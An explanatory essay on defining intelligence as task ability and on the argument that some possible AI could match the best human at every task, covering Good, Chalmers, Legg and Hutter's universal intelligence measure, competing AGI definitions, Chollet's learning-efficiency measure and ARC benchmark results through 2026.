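# Intelligence as task ability, and the argument that AI could match the best human at any task

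## What the argument says

Intelligence can be defined as the ability to perform tasks well, such as proving a theorem, diagnosing an illness or planning a journey. On this definition, the better a person or machine performs tasks, the more intelligent it is, and only the results count. Philosophers and AI researchers often combine this definition with the claim that the brain is a physical system, so a computer could in principle do whatever a brain does. They conclude that some possible AI would match the best human at any task.

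Much of the debate about advanced AI concerns superintelligence, the usual word for an AI that far exceeds the best humans in virtually all cognitive work. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, quoted in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), calls such a system "smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". People who debate whether it would be dangerous or useful first need some reason to think that machines could reach human ability at all.

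### Good's machine and Chalmers's grades

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Later writers start from this definition. It is functional, meaning that it concerns only what the machine achieves. The standard for each activity is the person who is cleverest at it, not the average person. Good added that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, which could design better ones again. He called the result an "intelligence explosion".

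In an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) considered whether machines might hit a "ceiling", at which they would translate languages and write music at great speed but without much inspiration. He thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling exists. He argued partly from evolution, which took billions of years to produce a human baby but spent only about a million of them on human forms. The hard part might therefore be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's latent intelligence would then cost many times more, and one with a baby Newton's only a small percentage more than that. This is a loose guess about engineering costs, but it is an early example of the idea that human genius is not a special point on the scale of intelligence.

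The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, replaced Good's single definition with three grades. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", his term for superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. Running a system faster does not raise its grade.

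In a report on a talk by Chalmers, published on the website of the IEET, a technology think tank, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci complained that Chalmers refused to define any of the three terms. Chalmers does define them in the published paper, but only by comparison. To simplify, he assumes that some measure assigns an intelligence value to every system, and he then shows how he would argue without that measure.

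### The five steps

Written out in order, the argument runs as follows.

1. Intelligence is the ability to do tasks.
2. The brain is a physical system whose behaviour a computer could in principle reproduce.
3. So for each task, some program does as well as the best human at it.
4. One system could hold all these programs.
5. So some possible AI matches the best human at every task.

Step 1 defines "intelligence" as task ability, meaning how well a system performs a stated task, judged by its outputs alone. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter give a related formal definition of intelligence as achieving goals across many environments. According to Good, Alan Turing did the same for "thinking" in 1950, taking it to mean answering questions in a human-like way over a teleprinter and so setting the metaphysics aside. Chalmers stipulates his definition because systems with superintelligent outputs would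 transform the world whether or not they were conscious or "truly" intelligent.

Step 2, the claim about nature, usually rests on brain emulation, a simulation of the brain's internal processes detailed enough to reproduce its behaviour approximately. Chalmers builds his own argument around it. A writer in the magazine Skeptic says that the brain "isn't magic" and that if carbon atoms have no essential role, we can imagine machines with all our cognitive abilities, but admits that how to build one remains unclear. In a Q&A on catastrophic AI risk, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio appeals to a scientific consensus that brains are biological machines and says there is no evidence that equally intelligent machines are impossible. A lack of evidence against such machines doesn't prove they are possible, but it does put some burden on anyone who thinks there is a barrier to say what it is.

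Step 3 applies this to one task at a time. Whoever does a task best owes that skill to a brain, and a program that reproduced the brain's behaviour closely enough would produce equally good answers. The match would have to be close because an approximate copy of a great mathematician might lose what made her great. The step also does not show that the program would be fast, and a very slow program would fail any task with a deadline.

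For some tasks, the argument doesn't need the claim about the brain, because a program already outperforms every human. *The Problem*, a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) warning that superintelligence would probably cause human extinction, gives the example of the board game Go. The program AlphaGo Zero started with no knowledge of the game and surpassed every human player in three days, without using any records of human games. This result settles step 3 for Go, but the argument still needs the claim about the brain for tasks where no such program is known yet.

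Step 4 is needed because even if every task has its program, as in step 3, it doesn't follow that a single system does well at every task. Similarly, everyone has a mother, but it doesn't follow that one person is everyone's mother. In his 1962 essay, Good imagined machines linked so tightly that it would be "a matter of definition whether we had one machine or several". Step 4 relies on a similar idea, though a bundle of programs would still need a way to select which one to run.

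Step 5 yields an existence argument. Its claim is that AI could match the best human at any task, which leaves open how to build such an AI and when it might arrive.

### The best human at any task

"The best human at any task" means whoever is best at each task, who may be a different person each time, rather than one person who is best overall. The following example gives three people invented scores out of 100 on three tasks.

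| | Proving theorems | Translating poetry | Diagnosing patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematician | 95 | 30 | 20 |
| Translator | 15 | 90 | 25 |
| Physician | 35 | 40 | 92 |
| Best human at each task | 95 | 90 | 92 |

No single person has all the scores in the bottom row. An AI meets the standard only if it scores at least 95, 90 and 92, and each of the three people falls far short of that on two of the three tasks. An AI that scored 100, 100 and 60 would also miss the standard, although it would beat everyone at the first two tasks. An AI that scored 60 on every task would miss it too, because each person would beat it at their own trade. Yet its average would be higher than any of theirs (the physician's is the highest, at just under 56), so on a scale that averaged the scores, it would count as Chalmers's AI+.

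The standard compares scores only within each column, so it doesn't require deciding whether 95 for theorems is worth more than 90 for poetry. An AI that meets the standard has task-by-task superiority over every person, meaning it is at least as good as each of them on every task.

If the table included all of humanity, the bottom row would be far higher. *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of the online AI policy paper Keep the Future Human, defines "full" AGI, or artificial general intelligence, by nearly the same standard and notes that no human has this type of intelligence. A large group of top experts would have it, if someone could combine them. The chapter also objects to the looser phrase "human-level AI", arguing that people differ so much at any kind of cognitive work that there is no single human level to reach.

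Other definitions of AGI are less demanding. The evaluation organisation METR reports in its guide, *AGI*, that OpenAI's charter refers to outperforming humans at "most economically valuable work", while the top level of a Google DeepMind scheme requires outperforming 100% of skilled humans. METR's own definition is AI that automates the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level. Step 5 is at the demanding end of this range, so it helps to know which definition a speaker means when they say that AGI is possible or has arrived.

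### Where the objections land

Critics of the argument disagree with different parts of it, and some of them would accept nearly everything that the others reject.

- Against step 1, John Searle and Ned Block argue that a system could reproduce human behaviour and still lack a mind or intelligence.
- Against step 2, J. R. Lucas, Roger Penrose and Hubert Dreyfus each deny that a computing machine could do all that human thought does, and some dualists hold that a non-physical mind acts on the brain.
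- Against step 3, an editor's note to Good's 1962 essay suggests that human investigators might draw on experiences "not translatable into machine language" (the editor had psychical research in mind).
- Against step 4, a critic can grant every separate program and deny that a collection of them amounts to one capable system.
- Step 5 follows if the others hold, so the complaint against it is that ability at tasks achieves little without knowledge and the power to act, as Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, maintains.

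### What arguments about catastrophic risk take from it

Writers who fear a catastrophe from AI use this conclusion to argue that human ability is not an upper limit for machines. MIRI lists this first among the key points of its case. Machines limited to the ability of a gifted person could still do harm, but people would at least be dealing with something of comparable ability.

The five steps give these writers part of what they want. If the argument is sound, the best possible AI must at least reach the bottom row of the table, which no single person does. The argument does not rule out a ceiling at that row, because a perfect emulation of the best mathematician is still only as good as the best mathematician. Chalmers notes that, past a certain point, emulating brains better does not produce more intelligent systems.

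The claim that AI could surpass the best human needs another premise. Chalmers thinks human processing is unlikely to be close to the limits of what is physically possible. Conn (2015), in *The Superintelligence Control Problem*, reports a similar judgement by the researcher Daniel Dewey, who adds that whole societies of human brains are probably far from those limits too. MIRI argues from hardware, since transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and from anatomy, since the width of the human birth canal limited the evolution of larger brains. These reasons to think AI could surpass us don't come from the five steps, and a critic could reject them while accepting step 5.

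The absence of a ceiling also does not imply a catastrophe. *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, a philosophy paper summarised in a forum post by its co-author, reconstructs the case for existential risk from two premises. The first combines two claims, that superintelligence is possible and that it would be out of human control, and the five steps bear only on whether it is possible. The second is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that nearly any level of intelligence is compatible with nearly any goal. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise points out that the step from superintelligence to risk assumes that superintelligence does not imply benevolence, an assumption a Kantian might well dispute. Luuk lists six conditions for a rapid catastrophe, and the existence of a superintelligent agent is only the first. The rest concern what the agent knows, what it can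 control and whether it misuses its power.

In one respect, the risk arguments require less than step 5 claims. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, observe that the worry about AI systems seeking power does not depend on any unified notion of general intelligence. Great skill at tasks useful for gaining power would be enough, and they suggest "supercapability" as a better name for this. Bengio agrees that an AI need not surpass humans in every way to be a major threat. Finding a task at which humans will always win would therefore refute step 5, but it would not show that AI is safe unless the task matters for keeping control.

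### Possible, likely and soon

The five steps, if they succeed, establish only that such an AI is possible. People often confuse this with the claims that somebody will build it and that somebody will build it soon. If somebody will build it soon, then somebody will build it, and if somebody will build it, then it is possible, but neither implication holds in reverse. For example, a pyramid twice the height of the Great Pyramid is possible, but that is no reason to expect anyone to build one.

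Chalmers concludes that there will be AI++ "absent defeaters", meaning anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Disasters could do this, but he thinks the most likely obstacle is a failure of motivation, in which people lose interest or actively prevent the work. Whether somebody will build the machine thus depends on human decisions, which are hard to predict from a theory of intelligence. *An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence* (2017) argues that AI++ probably will not be created, but allows that the chance of human-level AI might still be over 50%. Even if that reasoning is right, it gives no reason to think such a machine is impossible.

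Predicting when such machines will arrive takes different evidence, and past forecasts have been poor. Good guessed 1978 in his 1962 essay, and Chalmers reports that by 1965 Good was predicting an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. Good was wrong about the timing, but his errors don't show that such a machine is impossible. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him, though he put the chance of it arriving before 2100 at over one half. Bengio's estimate for superhuman AI fell from between 20 and 100 years to between 5 and 20 after he saw OpenAI's language models ChatGPT and GPT-4. MIRI would be moderately surprised if AI more capable than any human were still two decades away. All three think such machines are possible, and accepting the five steps doesn't commit a reader to any of their estimates.

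## Intelligence as the ability to do tasks

The first step of the argument takes intelligence to be the ability to do tasks. The fullest defence of this view comes from the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. They began by collecting some 70 definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007). They found three recurring features. Intelligence belongs to an agent that interacts with an environment, it has to do with success at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent adapts to different goals and environments. They combined these into one definition, on which intelligence is a measure of how well an agent can "achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

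This summary is closer to the AI researchers' definitions than to the others. Half of the researchers' 18 definitions use the word "goal", including Legg and Hutter's own, but none of the 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and groups of experts does. Fourteen of that second set mention learning or acquiring knowledge. Legg and Hutter say that learning and understanding are implicit in their summary, because they help an agent succeed in many environments. That is plausible, but it makes learning a means to intelligence, whereas the AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency at learning new skills. Legg and Hutter admit that it is hard to call any definition objectively correct, so the case for theirs has to be that it is clear, general and useful.

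### The formula, term by term

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter turned their sentence into a formula. In their model, an agent repeatedly sends an action to an environment, which sends back an observation and a reward. Nobody tells the agent its goal in words, so it has to work out what earns reward, much as a dog learns a trick from treats. In one of their examples, someone repeatedly tosses two coins, and a player who correctly guesses the number of heads keeps the coins. Guessing one head every time is the best policy if the coins are fair, but if they are biased, an intelligent player will eventually notice and change the guess.

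The formula gives each agent a single score:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π (pi) is the agent, which can be anything that chooses its next action from what has happened so far, including a person pressing buttons.
- μ (mu) is an environment. The sign Σ means a sum over every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
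- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K because a short loop can print it, whereas a long irregular string usually has no short program.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of program halves it.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's score, which Legg and Hutter call its universal intelligence.

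Some weighting is necessary because there are infinitely many environments, and they cannot all have the same share of a finite total. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight so that agents score higher if they use Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10, although a more complicated formula also fits those four numbers and gives 58 next. K measures how long a description an environment needs, not how difficult the environment is. A complex environment can be easy, for example if it gives full reward whatever the agent does.

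Because the score adds up results from many environments, luck matters less than it would in a single test. Suppose a stranger keeps offering you $10 notes and hands one over each time you say yes, but secretly plans to shoot you if you accept the thirteenth. A dim player who hasn't noticed the pattern might refuse that note and survive. Legg and Hutter use this case to show that the intelligent choice is the one most likely to succeed given what the agent knows, even if it sometimes turns out badly.

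Legg and Hutter also work out how some agents would rank. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low, because chess takes a fairly long program to describe and Deep Blue can do nothing else. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward scores higher. AIXI, a theoretical agent that always picks the action with the highest expected reward, ranks highest, though no computer could run it exactly. Legg and Hutter don't know where people would rank, but they suggest that humans might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms, since much of the brain is specialised for human senses. An agent could therefore have a higher Υ than any person and still translate poetry worse than the best human translator.

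Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. A practical test would have to estimate Υ from a sample of environments.

### A worked example

Suppose there are only three environments and two agents. Agent A does very well in the first environment and poorly in the others, while agent B does moderately well in the first and very well in the other two. The last two columns show K for each environment on two different computers, with the resulting weight in brackets.

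| Environment | A's expected reward | B's expected reward | K on first computer | K on second computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2 (0.25) | 1 (0.5) |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 3 (0.125) | 4 (0.0625) |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 5 (0.03125) | 5 (0.03125) |
| **A's score** | | | 0.256 | 0.469 |
| **B's score** | | | 0.266 | 0.334 |

On the first computer, A's score is 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.125 + 0.2 × 0.03125, or 0.256. The same calculation for B gives 0.266, so B scores slightly higher.

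The length of a program depends on the computer that runs it, because one computer may have a built-in command for something that takes several instructions on another. On the second computer, the first environment takes one bit less to describe and the second takes one bit more. Agent A now leads by 0.469 to 0.334, although both agents earn the same rewards as before.

### The choice of computer

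Using Legg and Hutter's formula requires picking a reference computer for measuring K. For many purposes the choice hardly matters, because any general-purpose computer can simulate any other using a fixed translation program, so switching computers changes K by no more than a constant. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), explains that this is good enough for predicting a sequence, where a change of computer adds only a fixed number of errors. Ranking agents requires more, because their order can flip even when no K changes by more than one bit, as in the example above.

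Legg and Hutter knew in 2007 that the ranking could change with the choice of reference computer, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple reference computers. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed how large the effect can be. They describe an environment where one first action leads to full reward forever and another leads to no reward forever, and they choose the reference computer so that this environment carries 99.9% of the total weight. An agent that happens to start with the right action scores above 0.999, and one that starts with the wrong action scores below 0.001, however clever it is afterwards. This takes only about ten bits, because making every other program ten bits longer divides its weight by roughly a thousand.

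Leike and Hutter prove more general results of the same kind. If AIXI uses one reference computer and the examiner uses another, AIXI can score almost as low as any agent can. Any agent that a computer can run, even one that does nothing, scores almost as high as possible for some choice of reference computer. They conclude that the measure, which Hutter helped to invent, is "entirely subjective".

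A defender can reply that nobody would choose such a contrived computer, and Leike and Hutter agree that the ones in their proofs are unnatural. But it is hard to define a natural one. One suggestion is to accept only computers that need only a short translation program to or from some standard machine, but that requires choosing the standard machine. Markus Müller tried to find natural computers by looking at how easily they simulate one another, but the calculation had no stable answer.

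So the formula does not give a neutral score for intelligence. The choice of computer does not affect the rewards, since agent A earns 0.9 in the first environment whichever computer measures K. If one agent did at least as well as the other in all three environments, its score could not be lower on any computer. Someone who defines intelligence as task ability can therefore accept Leike and Hutter's result and give up only the claim that there is one correct way to average over tasks.

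### Why judge by outputs?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligence to cause human extinction, defend a functional definition of intelligence in *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They point out that in thirty years humans have won 77 Nobel Prizes in Chemistry while chimpanzees have won none. They attribute this to something about human brains, which they think deserves a name even though nobody can define it precisely. They argue that powerful machines could kill people who had never settled what intelligence is, just as a forest fire burns people who know no chemistry.

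Yudkowsky and Soares use the word "intelligence" to mean capabilities, not the inner processes that produce them. They imagine an AI that does world-class science thousands of times faster than the best scientists. It would have an enormous effect on the world even if it reached its conclusions in an inhuman way and so, by some definitions, wasn't truly intelligent.

The Nobel comparison is weaker than it looks, because prizewinners also rely on schools, laboratories and centuries of written chemistry. People who lived 20,000 years ago had brains much like ours but knew almost no chemistry. The comparison also suggests that intelligence is something in the brain that causes the achievements, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares's definition covers only the achievements a system is capable of. Their definition is reasonable for their purpose, since they want to know what machines might do to us. A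 psychologist who wants to explain how people do chemistry has good reason to use "intelligence" for the cause.

Chalmers stipulates a behavioural measure for the same reason. He counts dispositions as well as actual behaviour, so a system that would do well at a task counts as intelligent even if nobody has set it that task. He also holds that a system which copied a brain's internal computational structure as well as its outputs would have the important inner features of a mind, such as consciousness, but the stipulation lets him leave the dispute over that claim for later. His conclusion about superintelligence therefore concerns only outputs, and anyone who wants to say that such a machine would have a mind needs a further argument.

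Legg and Hutter call their approach "unabashedly functional". Their measure covers every environment a computer could simulate, so it already reflects understanding if understanding improves an agent's performance in any of them. If it doesn't, they see no practical reason to care about it. They also leave efficiency out of the definition, arguing that a rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a person would not be more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. This helps the argument from brain simulation, because the simulation might be a huge and wasteful program, and that would not count against its intelligence.

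### Task-based definitions of AGI

Most definitions of AGI also focus on the tasks a system can do. METR quotes one from 1997 that required AI to be usable in nearly any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI by the standard of most economically valuable work, but it also requires systems to be "highly autonomous", a requirement beyond task ability. A system that did excellent work but needed a person to approve every step might not qualify. OpenAI's undated page *Our vision for the future of AGI* more loosely describes AGI as AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans", without specifying any tasks. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, repeats the company's mission of making AGI benefit everyone but doesn't define the term.

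Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI framework (Morris et al., 2023) grades systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they cover. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) report in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* that a "Competent" general system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an "Expert" one at the 90th, and a "Virtuoso" one at the 99th, just below the top level, "Superhuman". The framework placed the general systems of around 2024 below all of these, at "Emerging". It rated AlphaGo, an earlier version of the Go program, a narrow "Virtuoso".

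*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such criteria, notes that the framework classifies systems by what they can do, not how they do it. Physical abilities make a system more general, but the framework doesn't require them. The survey also reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to sorting systems into just "narrow" and "general" and propose five degrees of generality instead.

Google DeepMind has since changed its emphasis. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) builds on the levels but proposes a list of the important aspects of human cognition that an AGI should be able to match. According to the paper, existing tests don't cover the full range of human cognition and lack sound comparisons with people. Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, announced the framework in March along with a public competition to build better tests. Hendrycks and colleagues take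 a similar approach in *A Definition of AGI*, using a "well-educated adult" as the human standard.

| Definition | Tasks | Whom the AI must match or beat |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Most economically valuable work | Humans, not further specified |
| Levels of AGI, "Expert" | Most tasks, with physical ones optional | 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| Levels of AGI, "Superhuman" | The same | All humans |
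| *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* | The important aspects of human cognition | Humans |
| *A Definition of AGI* | Ten areas of cognition | A well-educated adult |
| Step 5 of the argument | Any task | The best human at each task |

Suppose an AI did most paid work better than a typical employee but was worse at mathematics than every leading mathematician. On an ordinary reading, it would meet the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, but it would fall short of step 5.

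Some definitions use economic results instead of tasks. METR mentions two, $100 billion in profits and world economic growth of 10%. These are easy to check, but profits also depend on prices, competitors and the law, so they are a poor guide to what a system can do.

### An endless list of tasks

People keep inventing new tasks, so nobody can list them all or test a system on every one. Legg and Hutter respond by separating the definition of a property from the test for it. Mathematicians, for example, define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity, although nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity. If they defined randomness by a fixed set of tests, someone could design a sequence that passed every test and still followed a pattern. Intelligence tests have the same weakness when given to machines. A program with separate routines for shape puzzles, number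 series and verbal analogies might get a respectable IQ score but be almost useless for anything else.

The argument is that whichever task a critic names, some program could match the best person at it, so it doesn't need a complete list of tasks. New tasks are more of a problem for step 4, which combines all the programs into one system, because a system built for existing tasks may not be able to do new ones. Legg and Hutter remark that if someone changed the rules of chess, the champion Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would need its engineers to adapt it. A defender of step 4 could answer by including emulations of whole people, who can adapt to new tasks, as well as copies of their separate skills.

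The argument has a serious problem, though, if "any task" includes every environment a computer could simulate. Leike and Hutter prove that no agent can do at least as well as another in all of these environments and better in some. Their proof takes a point where two agents would act differently and constructs an environment that rewards one choice forever and the other never. Suppose Anna and Ben would act differently in the same situation. One environment rewards Anna's choice and another rewards Ben's. Because the two environments look identical until that choice, no AI can match Anna in the first and Ben in the second.

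This would refute step 5 if such environments counted as tasks. Counting only stated tasks, where the system knows what it has to do before it starts, avoids the problem. If someone told the AI which of the two environments it was in, it could choose correctly in both. Ordinary tasks such as proving a theorem or diagnosing a patient are stated tasks, so the restriction weakens the argument only slightly.

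### Which human?

The objection that there is no single human level also applies to percentiles. The 50th percentile of skilled Go players is a much higher standard if "skilled" means professionals than if it means members of a local club. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of AGI definitions, similarly criticizes Google DeepMind's levels for relying on human percentiles without fully specifying how these translate into levels. IQ scores don't solve this problem, because they also compare a person with a group. Legg and Hutter wanted an absolute measure partly because some machines might perform many orders of magnitude better than others.

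The standard in step 5 avoids most of this, because the best Go player is the same no matter how many weaker players count as skilled. The "Superhuman" level has the same advantage over the lower levels.

The best human performance changes over time and depends on what tools people may use. Anyone with a calculator can multiply large numbers faster than the best person doing it mentally, and playing chess with a chess program is a poor test of human ability. A fair comparison has to specify a date and the permitted tools. Some tasks also have no agreed best performer. Two juries might rank the same poetry translators in opposite orders, so the claim that an AI matches the best of them is definite only if it specifies a jury or a written standard. These are reasons to state the comparison carefully, but they don't suggest that some human performance is beyond machines.

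### Who chooses the tasks?

Even with a clear reference person, somebody has to decide which tasks count. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) cites Attard-Frost's definition of intelligence as "value-dependent cognitive performance", under which the people measuring intelligence help to determine what intelligent action is. OpenAI's charter is especially open to this objection because it defines AGI by economically valuable work. Looking after other people's children at a nursery counts as such work, but looking after your own may not, because it is unpaid.

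Legg and Hutter saw the same problem in human intelligence tests, some of which favour logic puzzles and others language. They hoped that a measure based on computation would be free of any particular culture. Their measure is probably less tied to human interests than an IQ test, but it still depends on an arbitrary choice of reference computer. Giving every possible problem equal weight would not help either, because all methods of solving problems would then do equally well on average, according to the "no free lunch" theorem. Legg and Hutter avoid this result only because they also chose to give simple environments more weight.

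*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* observes that the selection of benchmarks for the Levels of AGI, and any later revision, remain linked to Google DeepMind, which builds the kind of systems that the levels grade. The company therefore has an interest in how the tests turn out.

The objection is right about any definition that refers to "most tasks" or combines results into one score. It applies less to a claim about a single task. People can disagree about how much medical diagnosis matters and still agree on whether a program diagnosed more patients correctly than the best physician. Values may also be needed to choose tasks for a particular purpose. Someone worried about AI seizing power should test the skills useful for that, while a hospital should test others. The psychologist Steven Pinker also defines intelligence relative to a goal.

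Step 5 lets the critic name the task they value most and ask whether a machine could match the best person at it. If someone replaces "any task" with "most tasks", the choice of tasks can decide the result, just as the choice of computer decided the comparison between agents A and B.

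## Intelligence as learning ability or as an inner process

Many people deny that doing tasks well is enough for intelligence. Some think intelligence depends on how efficiently a system learns new tasks, while others think it depends on what happens inside the system as it does a task. Chollet has worked out the learning view in the most detail, along with a series of tests for learning efficiency.

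### How to buy a skill

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that developers can give a system as much skill at a known task as they like without making it any better at learning. One way is to build in the knowledge. If an engineer solves an IQ puzzle and writes her solution as a program, the program is no more intelligent than a sheet of paper with a proof on it. Another way is to add data. Chollet imagines a program that stores past situations with a good response to each, and handles a new situation by looking up the most similar one. With unlimited data from any one video game, the program could master that game, but it would be useless at a different one.

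His real example is OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2. It trained on 45,000 years' worth of play and beat top human players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people well below champion level found reliable ways to beat it within days. It could play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100.

People tend to overrate such programs because skill at a task is better evidence of general learning ability in a person than in a program. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a good human player must have learned it, and someone who can learn chess can probably learn many other things. A chess program may have reached the same strength by a method that doesn't help with anything else. Chollet concludes that no single task demonstrates intelligence unless the task is to learn many kinds of new skills.

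### Chollet's formula

Chollet turns this into a formula. Leaving out some weights, a system's score on one task is:

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

- Skill is how well the system performs after training.
- Priors are the relevant knowledge it starts with, measured as the share of the shortest good solution that it already contains.
- Experience is the relevant new information it receives in training. Information that the system fails to absorb counts again when it comes round again, so a slow learner runs up more experience.
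- Generalisation difficulty is how much the test demands beyond the training. It is the share of the solution that the system can't get from its starting knowledge or from the simplest program that succeeds in training.

Suppose three systems all end up playing a game perfectly. System A starts with half the solution and learns the rest the first time it sees it. System B starts with the same half but has to see the rest three times to learn it. System C has the whole solution built in.

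| System | Skill | Priors | Experience | Generalisation difficulty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| B | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A, B and C are equal in task ability. On Chollet's measure, A is twice as intelligent as B, and C scores zero because the game contains nothing new for it.

Chollet defines a system's overall intelligence as its average score over a chosen range of tasks, weighted by how much we value each one, and he accepts that these values are subjective. He also measures information by the length of the shortest program, as Legg and Hutter do, so nobody can calculate his score exactly either. He offers his definition as a useful target for research, not as the one true definition.

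The better measure depends on what you want to know. A system like C would suit a hospital that treats only known diseases, but a hospital facing an unknown disease would want one like A.

Chollet's definition would not defeat the argument that AI could match the best human. A close enough emulation of someone's brain would copy how she learns as well as what she knows, so it would start with the same priors and need the same experience to learn something new. But the definition does rule out treating skill at one task as enough evidence of intelligence. AlphaGo Zero's victories at Go, for example, are weak evidence of how well it would learn anything else.

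### The ARC puzzles

Chollet's paper also introduced a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle gives about three examples, each showing a coloured grid before and after a hidden rule is applied. The rule might be to complete a symmetrical pattern, or to extend a diagonal line until it bounces off an obstacle. The test-taker then gets a new grid and has three tries to draw the result from scratch.

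Chollet designed the puzzles to control each quantity in the formula. To keep priors equal, he based them only on knowledge he thinks is close to innate in people, such as the persistence of objects, simple geometry and counting to about ten. The handful of examples limits experience. Every puzzle is different and some are secret, so developers can't prepare their systems for them. Skill is the fraction of puzzles solved. Chollet admitted that he had not measured the puzzles' generalisation difficulty or shown that success at them predicts success at anything else. He also warned that someone might find a shortcut to solving them.

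People do well at these puzzles. Two testers scored 97% and 98% on the original secret set and together solved all of it, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on a competition to solve the second version. In 2019 Chollet knew of no machine-learning method that could tackle the puzzles. By late 2026 several leading models scored 98.5% on the original version, according to *Results* from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests and that Chollet co-founded.

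The foundation doubts that these scores reflect learning alone. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how a developer could have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning. The real test, which was designed so that such preparation wouldn't help, would then contain little that was new to the model. As evidence, the paper cites Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which correctly matched 3 to green and 6 to magenta, although its instructions mentioned neither ARC nor the colour code. This suggests that the model's training data included ARC puzzles, but doesn't show how much they raised its score.

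### ARC-AGI-3 and its results

The third version, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and replaced the puzzles with small turn-based games. Players see a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody tells them the rules or how to win, so they must learn both by trying. The designers keep 110 of the 135 games private and deliberately made them different from the public ones.

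The score depends on the number of moves, and reasoning between moves doesn't lower it. If the human baseline for a level is 10 moves and an AI takes 100, it scores (10/100)², or 1%. An AI that finished every level in twice the baseline number of moves would score 25%, so a low score can mean that the AI learned slowly or that it failed to finish levels.

The baseline comes from members of the public who had never seen the games. Ten people tried each game, and the designers kept only games that at least two of them completed. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two people solved each game, which is a lower standard than one person solving them all.

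| Date (2026) | Model | Set-up | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Official, without tools | 0.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Official | 7.8% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's own | 38.3% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Official | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

The same model can get very different scores depending on the kind of memory the set-up gives it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a run of GPT-5.6 Sol that kept the model's reasoning from one move to the next and summarised older material. The official set-up discarded that reasoning after every move, as The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains, and a person who kept forgetting why they had made their last move would also do badly.

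Chollet replied that general-purpose settings are fair if every customer can use them, but software made for the benchmark is not. In the foundation's early experiments, for example, one hand-made set-up raised Opus 4.6 from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0.0% on another game. The people who made the set-up had done much of the learning in the first game.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from two set-ups. In the Standard set-up, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long sessions. With the adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

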